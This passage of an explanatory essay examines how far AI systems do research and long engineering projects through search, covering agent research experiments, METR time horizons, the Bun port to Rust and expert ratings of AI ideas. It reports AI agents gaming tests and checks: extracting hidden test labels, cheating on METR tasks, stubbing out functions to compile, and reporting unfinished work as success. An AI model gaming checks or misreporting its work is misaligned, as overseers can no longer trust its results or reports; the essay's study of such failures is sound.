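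The Riemann hypothesis is the strongest evidence against this kind of selection. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pointed out that people had for decades named it in advance as the mathematical result that would signal dangerously capable AI. He said it was reasonable to suspect that AI's earlier results were on famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This is a good answer to the claim that companies choose their targets afterwards, but it only addresses how hard the problem was and doesn't explain how Claude solved it.

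A finished proof, like the 418 km route to Bucharest, doesn't show how it was found. Claude may have found the steps of the Riemann proof only after thousands of dead ends, or it may have recognized them almost immediately as the natural ones to try. Written reasoning gives some evidence, but it doesn't show what happened inside each forward pass. Nobody has examined the networks behind these discoveries the way Jenner and colleagues examined Leela.

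The logs of the Navier–Stokes effort show that outer search took place, but not whether the proof needed all of it or how much a stronger network could have skipped. The company could test this by giving the same model the same problem many times, with limits ranging from one page of reasoning to billions of tokens, and recording how often it succeeds. This would be the equivalent of switching off AlphaGo Zero's search. The company would have to use the weights from before the announcement, since any later model may have been trained on the proof.

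## AI systems doing AI research

AI research consists mainly of choosing questions, forming ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging results. For example, a researcher who wants a language model to flatter its users less first has to decide that flattery is more worth fixing than the model's other faults. Then she needs an idea, such as training the model on its own blunter answers, and a program that carries it out. She runs the experiment, checks whether flattery fell, and decides whether to continue or try something else. The evidence that AI can do this work is much stronger for some parts than for others.

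### Writing code and running experiments

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or in their training data. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are organized and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its examples. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and graphics processors for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

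The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

Anthropic gives every new model a narrower test, in which it must make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting program is and doesn't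 translate into real training runs. Comparing the models is still informative because they all started from the same program.

This test suits a system that searches by trial and error. It times each attempt and catches broken programs, so the model can try many familiar techniques and keep those that help.

### Ideas that a score can test

An AI system's research ideas are easier to judge when the problem has a numerical score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) describes a 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main test, both the weak and strong models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The weak model had half a billion weights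 and the strong one had four billion. The weak model's labels were often wrong, and a good method would make the strong model use what it had already learned instead of copying the mistakes.

Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $s$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and $c$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if $w$ were 60% and $c$ were 80%, a PGR of 0.5 would mean that $s$ was 70%.

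Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best one recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is unequal because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked for 112. The researchers also weren't looking for new methods.

One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, first finds a pattern inside the strong model that seems to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the weak label. Next, it makes random changes to some of the weights and favours changes that make the model confident and consistent when the two replies swap places. Finally, it combines 16 models trained this way. Machine-learning researchers would recognize all of these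 techniques, but the agents still had to find a combination that worked.

The agents found such combinations largely by running experiments. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This worked much worse than letting the agents form ideas as results came in, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. These informal observations suggest that Claude's learned knowledge is useful for proposing ideas but much less useful for predicting which will work.

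The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but not programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly, since they tried only one way of asking the model for its preferences.

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, finding ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On programming data, they ran the programs to see which worked. They could also extract hidden test labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Because they allowed unlimited submissions, the 0.97 may partly reflect fitting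 to the test. The results on other data are better evidence that the methods work.

### Twenty-eight researchers against the agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a similar system on ten known faults of language models, including flattery, deception and inventing facts. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each test took about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a run could last up to 48 hours.

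Several benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on only some of them. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

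The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults. The top methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

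But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was the best of about 150 tested methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. The result shows that 150 trials with feedback beat a few expert guesses without feedback, which supports the value of search more than the idea that Claude has better ideas than people. On three of the seven faults, no human idea passed the checks with a score above zero, so even experts had trouble predicting what would work.

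The agents' ideas were mostly conventional. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own answers that didn't flatter the user, building on a published technique. For power-seeking, 95% used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The agents closed 29.4% of the gap for flattery with the literature survey, and 20.7% in a single test without it.

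The human ideas weren't obviously more original than the agents'. A language model rated the novelty of the human ideas at 36 out of 100 for flattery and 41 for power-seeking, and the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 and 42. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that the model considered novel, the agents' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. The novel method did much better than the usual one in conversations testing for power-seeking, but worse in those testing for flattery. A language model's novelty ratings are weak evidence, but they suggest that the agents can be pushed away from their usual methods.

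Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help either, as they did about as well in 30 such runs as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that giving each agent a different broad direction produced faster progress and a higher final score, because agents without one crowded into a few approaches. The literature survey may explain the difference, since it gave Chen and colleagues' agents many directions to choose from.

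Cheating was less common than in the earlier experiment. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in most of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

### Judging results and starting again

In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents had no numerical measure of whether they had answered the question. The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

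The authors said that the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the ones they had first considered themselves. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them quickly. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it argued that the detector it had been asked to design couldn't exist and wrote a paper about its negative results. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals inside the model that no usable ones existed. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000.

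The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a fresh agent that had no information about the failed approaches, but they rarely did.

This is a failure of search in the broad sense. The agents could propose candidates, test them and get useful criticism, but they stopped exploring too early and didn't go back. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with a similar result. Language models in simulated laboratories could extend known findings but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

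The study has serious limits. It covers only two papers, and its graders were co-authors who knew that an AI had written the submissions and had their own favourite approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the available material. In a rerun of the question about tables, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on different software, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days and found a realistic dataset. The agents had to submit something, which may have encouraged a paper about a negative result. Stronger models have appeared since, so the study is weak evidence of what the best systems could do by late 2026.

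Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This doesn't mean the models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice was poor. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

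### Choosing the question

People chose the problem in all these experiments, and in the two with numerical scores they also defined success. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The person who notices the fault and works out how to measure it may therefore have done the hardest part.

Dependence on measurement can also affect which questions researchers ask. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and that AI adoption reduced the range of research topics by 4.6%. They argue that AI attracts researchers to problems that have plenty of data and results that are easy to score. Productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, which would explain some of the difference in output.

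Reports from inside OpenAI show the same division of labour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says the company's researchers used agents more at every stage of research between January and August, but seldom used them for high-level planning.

### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human work. That figure measures how much the agents work, so a dozen failed attempts can add more to it than one success.

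Anthropic published its own index that month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated closely on more than 90%, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check it.

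According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace. The figures above seem to suggest a larger speedup, of several times.

A rough calculation shows how both could be true. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go

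$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. If collaboration also made another 64% of the work one and a half times as fast, the total speedup would be about 1.9. The index may not measure shares of working time, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much the remaining work can hold back the total. Experiments also have to wait for computing power, however quickly somebody writes the code.

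Researchers themselves report a larger effect. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and considered it little evidence about the overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it.

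### Variations on known techniques

The experiments fit the hypothesis that much of AI research consists of changing known techniques and checking whether a number improves. A system that extends learned patterns and tests the results could do this work without deep new ideas. Developing a new paradigm, meaning a different basic way of building or training AI, might require more than this.

Anthropic similarly argues that ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't measure how much progress comes from each kind of work. A few ideas like the transformer could matter more than thousands of small improvements. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

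For problems with a good score, Wen's and Chen's experiments support the hypothesis. They also show that extending patterns alone isn't enough, because untested ideas from both Claude and the experts often failed. Even routine AI research seems to need search at the time of use. But the agents searched externally, by running experiments and reading the results, which gives no reason to think that the network must also search internally.

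*Beyond hill climbing* (Air Street Press, 2026) reports on a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team. She said that AI agents working on open problems improve quickly and then level off, while human experts keep improving. In her view, the agents are good at combining known methods but weak at exploring unfamiliar ones.

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, provides data on this curve for seven problems in machine-learning engineering. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved since then, so the point where people overtake agents probably comes much later now. Chen and colleagues' agents kept finding better methods over many hours, but no people worked on the same problems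 with the same feedback, so it is unknown whose curve would have flattened first. Kirgis and colleagues mention a more recent test by Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they could write notes on what they had learned.

Such plateaus may occur because a system that always keeps the best-scoring option can get stuck. Raileanu gives the example of trying to build a personal computer in the 1800s. Improving the abacus wouldn't have worked, because electronic computers needed the vacuum tube, which engineers developed for radio. She suggests also rewarding ideas for being new or interesting, but neither quality can be measured reliably, so for now she uses a language model to assess both. Her team has also built DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million AI research tasks. Training on more varied tasks helped agents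 with problems they hadn't seen, though all of these tasks still have a score.

The transformer's history complicates the distinction between ordinary research and new paradigms. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced it in 2017 as a better system for machine translation, which had a standard performance metric. Translation systems already used attention, the transformer's central mechanism, and the radical step was to remove the recurrent network used alongside it. An agent that removed parts and measured the effect could conceivably have found this design without knowing that it would become the basis of modern language models.

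Other ideas look bad at first, and a search that relies on quick tests would probably miss them. Chen and colleagues' agents could test only for benefits that appeared within half an hour of training on a small model. Wen and colleagues found that directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on small models, although they might work on more capable ones.

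## Engineering and long projects

Designing a chip or writing a large program can take a team months or years, while the agents in the AI research experiments worked for hours or days. Long projects could be hard for AI simply because there are more chances to make a mistake, which has little to do with search. They could also be hard because they involve problems that nobody has faced before, which has more to do with search.

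### How METR measures task length

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives AI agents the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Contractors with about five years' experience attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to use expert estimates instead.
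2. The AI agent makes six attempts at each task.
3. Reviewers look for attempts that cheated and rescore them.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and finds where it crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, so $\beta$ is about 0.6. The curve then gives it an 81% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a 40-hour task.

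The o3 value below comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the GPT-5 value comes from METR's page. The other values come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1.8 hours | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2.3 hours | – | – |
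| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

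### Why long horizons are uncertain

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. An estimate above 16 hours therefore depends on a few of the longest tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond them.

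GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much those few tasks matter. METR (2026) detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

| How METR scores the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
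|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The curve is also quite flat, so a modest change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. With Opus 4.6's value of $\beta$, raising the chance of success on a 12-hour task from 50% to 73% would increase the horizon about fivefold.

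Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took humans between two and 30 minutes barely became harder for AI as they got longer. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

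The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

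### Errors that add up

Suppose a project has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of going right, and any mistake ruins the project. The chance of success is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000. Even a very reliable system would fail at most long projects if it never corrected its mistakes.

Checking changes this a great deal. The table assumes the system checks each step and gets one chance to repair any error it finds.

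| Checking and repair | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Finds 90% of errors and repairs 99% of those | 90% | 34% |
| Finds 50% of errors and repairs 99% of those | 60% | 0.6% |
| Finds 90% of errors and repairs 50% of those | 58% | 0.4% |

A system can fix a slip by repeating the step. That doesn't help if the planned method can't work, for example because a supplier has stopped making a part. Repeating the step is then like the traveller returning to Fagaras when the road to Bucharest is closed. The system needs another method, and if nobody foresaw the failure, it may have no stored response that fits. By Barnett and Gillen's argument, this part of long projects needs search.

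A system can still learn general habits for dealing with surprises, such as undoing the last change or reading the error message. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Growing horizons are therefore evidence that models recover better from mistakes, but don't show whether they do so through learned habits or search.

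METR's results also suggest that compounding slips aren't the main reason for failure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If independent slips gave every task a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time, so the result usually depended on something about the particular task.

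The 80% horizons support the same conclusion. If Opus 4.6 failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours, but METR estimates 70 minutes. The same calculation implies 95 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 114 for GPT-5.2, while METR estimates 49 and 66. This is weaker evidence than GPT-5's repeated attempts, because the uncertainty intervals are wide and all three models faced the same tasks.

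The tasks took people similar amounts of time, so GPT-5's pattern separates length from other kinds of difficulty. But it doesn't isolate novelty, since a model might always fail at a task because it lacks a piece of knowledge, because the test is faulty, or because the task needs an unfamiliar approach.

METR's time horizon confounds the length of a task with the need to adapt during it. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. This makes the measure more relevant to real projects, but a longer horizon could mean that a model works more steadily, adapts better, or both.

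### Designs with many requirements

The same arithmetic applies to an engineering design, with requirements in place of steps. Suppose a model proposes a bracket that has to meet ten independent requirements, such as strength, weight and cost, and has a 90% chance of meeting each. A single proposal has about a 35% chance of meeting all ten. If a simulator can test every requirement, generating ten proposals and keeping the best raises the chance of meeting all ten to about 99%.

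Sampling whole designs stops working as the number of requirements grows. If a proposal has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 100 requirements, only about one proposal in 38,000 would meet them all. A system that keeps a proposal and repairs its faults would have about ten to fix on average, but this is easy only if the repairs don't interfere with each other. Thickening a wing's main beam makes it stronger but also heavier, which can violate another requirement.

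Building on earlier attempts should help most when a problem has many parts that the system can improve separately. This may explain why building on earlier programs helped AlphaEvolve, while independent samples often matched evolution in Gideoni and colleagues' tests. But these were compact mathematical and programming problems whose solutions could be checked quickly, so they are only indirect evidence about aircraft or chips.

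### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a large program, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs, and its command-line tool has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised the work and describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which had bought Bun and employs him.

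The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. The agents finished the translation in 11 days:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express patterns from Zig in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for faults.
3. Up to 64 agents worked through about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
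4. Agents repaired the program until it passed Bun's existing tests on six platforms. On one of them, Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests and almost 1.4 million individual checks.

Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. There is some outside evidence that the result works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Anthropic's coding assistant and found signs that it was already running the new Bun.

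Sumner's own estimate of three engineers working for a year comes to about 6,000 hours. This doesn't mean that Claude had a 6,000-hour time horizon, because agents could translate many files separately, so METR wouldn't count the whole project as one long task. Sumner also monitored the agents for most of the 11 days.

Sumner intervened when problems arose that the tests and the guide didn't cover. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the code ran commands that hid or erased each other's changes, so he had Claude forbid those commands. Later, agents made the program compile by replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Although the agents did an enormous amount of repair work, a person noticed when the whole process was going wrong.

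The port is the clearest evidence here that a project can be long without being new. The old program specified almost everything the new one should do, and the compiler and tests showed the agents where they had failed. The search took place outside the network, with an unusually good verifier. The agents could draw most of their proposals from familiar programming patterns.

Following those patterns sometimes caused errors. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves that code out of the release version. One translated check contained code the program needed, so a feature broke only in the release version. Bun's huge test suite missed such errors, which are what one would expect from a system that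 extends a familiar pattern slightly too far.

### Work that is hard to check

Agents do worse when nobody can write such a test suite. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is an experienced user's account of working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, vaguely specified tasks, the models often stopped early, skipped the difficult parts and reported success.

In one case, a user asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation while waiting for another. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

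A second AI reviewer helped but often believed misleading reports. In the arithmetic above, this lowers the share of errors the system finds. The user deliberately gave the models harder tasks than most people do, and Opus 4.6 left less work unfinished than Opus 4.5. He gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would greatly diminish within a year, though he expected similar ones to remain on tasks where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

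METR's November update included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models may lack a kind of search that judgment needs, or they may have had less useful practice, because developers find it harder to train models on work without clear scores.

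Company data suggest that even short tasks in ordinary work are harder than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports that models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one. Naam also reports that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

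Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who start with little knowledge of a project, while an employee who knows the code may do the same task up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a factor of ten still leaves a three- or fourfold gap. METR's earlier studies also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

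The comparison shows that short tasks can be harder than long ones, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of novelty. An agent can fail at a nine-minute task because nobody told it about a company's unusual file format, and supplying that information would help more than search. To isolate the effect of novelty, researchers could repeat a project like the Bun port with a newly invented programming language, keeping the length, tests and instructions the same.

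### Long tasks without written steps

Researchers can also compare what a model does over many steps with what it can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

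A 40-hour working week is 60 to 160 times as long as 15 to 40 minutes. This ratio is very rough because the two measurements use different tasks, but it suggests that Astra's success on long projects depends heavily on written reasoning, tools and feedback. That fits the view that most of the search in long projects happens outside the network.

But the horizon without written reasoning is growing quickly. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that it could pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra also became much better at tasks that require several steps in sequence, such as computing hashes and following chains of facts. More of the work that once needed written steps now seems to happen inside the network, through either better learned shortcuts or inner search. The test suite is now almost too easy for Astra, so it can't measure the change precisely, and scores alone can't show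 whether shortcuts or search produced it.

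## Expert surveys and forecasts

No test suite can score a new research idea, so researchers who want to know whether AI has good ones usually ask experts. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran the largest survey of this kind. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged AI ideas derived from their own papers:

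1. The researchers gathered 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences.
2. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, its background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded cases where the background gave a hypothesis away.
3. They asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.
4. Each scientist received five clearly different proposals and rated their novelty, feasibility and chance of being true, and whether they would adopt them.

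Models that answer without a long chain of reasoning proposed ideas very similar to one another's. Reasoning models' ideas covered a wider range, though the study couldn't establish whether that range was wider or narrower than that of the scientists' ideas.

The models also proposed null hypotheses, such as "this drug has no effect on sleep", even less often than scientists, who rarely propose them. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because journals publish few null results, so few appear in the models' training data. A model could presumably write a null hypothesis if asked, so the gap is in which ideas it proposes. One would expect this gap in a system that extends the patterns of published science.

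Bao and colleagues go further and say that systems drawing only on published literature are "condemned to recombination". Their ratings can't establish this, because they measure scientists' opinions of an idea and not the process that produced it. A scientist might rate a hypothesis partly reproduced from the model's training data above one the model derived independently. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated them less novel, so they could mark an idea down for being original.

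The study also received only about one response for every 18 papers. The scientists who replied were similar to the others in field and seniority, but may have had different attitudes to AI. The models couldn't run experiments or revise their ideas, so the study provides little evidence about systems that can.

In an earlier survey, reported in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 research group leaders rated AI-generated ideas for their own fields and gave about a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. Ideas that combined concepts a program had predicted would be highly cited together scored no higher than ideas from random pairs of concepts, which is some evidence that good combinations are hard to pick.

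### Carrying the ideas out

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared AI ideas with experts' ideas. In the study, 49 researchers in natural language processing wrote one idea each, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

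The people probably weren't offering their best ideas. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying them out. New reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

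| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. They also ended lower, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. It is safe to conclude that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but not that the human ideas were better. As in the AI research experiments, judging an idea by reading its proposal was a poor substitute for testing it.

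The 2024 study also found a limit on repeated sampling. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. If one distinct idea in 1,000 were excellent, 4,000 distinct ideas would have a 98% chance of including at least one excellent idea, while 200 would have an 18% chance.

Language models' research ideas may be becoming more varied. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports that newer Gemma and Qwen models produce more varied ideas than older versions when they work without retrieved papers. But the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each look novel compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates, so researchers have to measure variety across the whole set.

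### Whether AI can judge ideas

A system that could recognize good ideas by itself could search through thousands of them without waiting for people or experiments. Bao and colleagues had three AI judges rate the same ideas that the scientists had rated. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the judges gave nearly every idea a score slightly above the middle of the scale. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that AI judges preferred research questions written by models to those written by the papers' authors, while human experts found the models' questions narrow or too close to their source.

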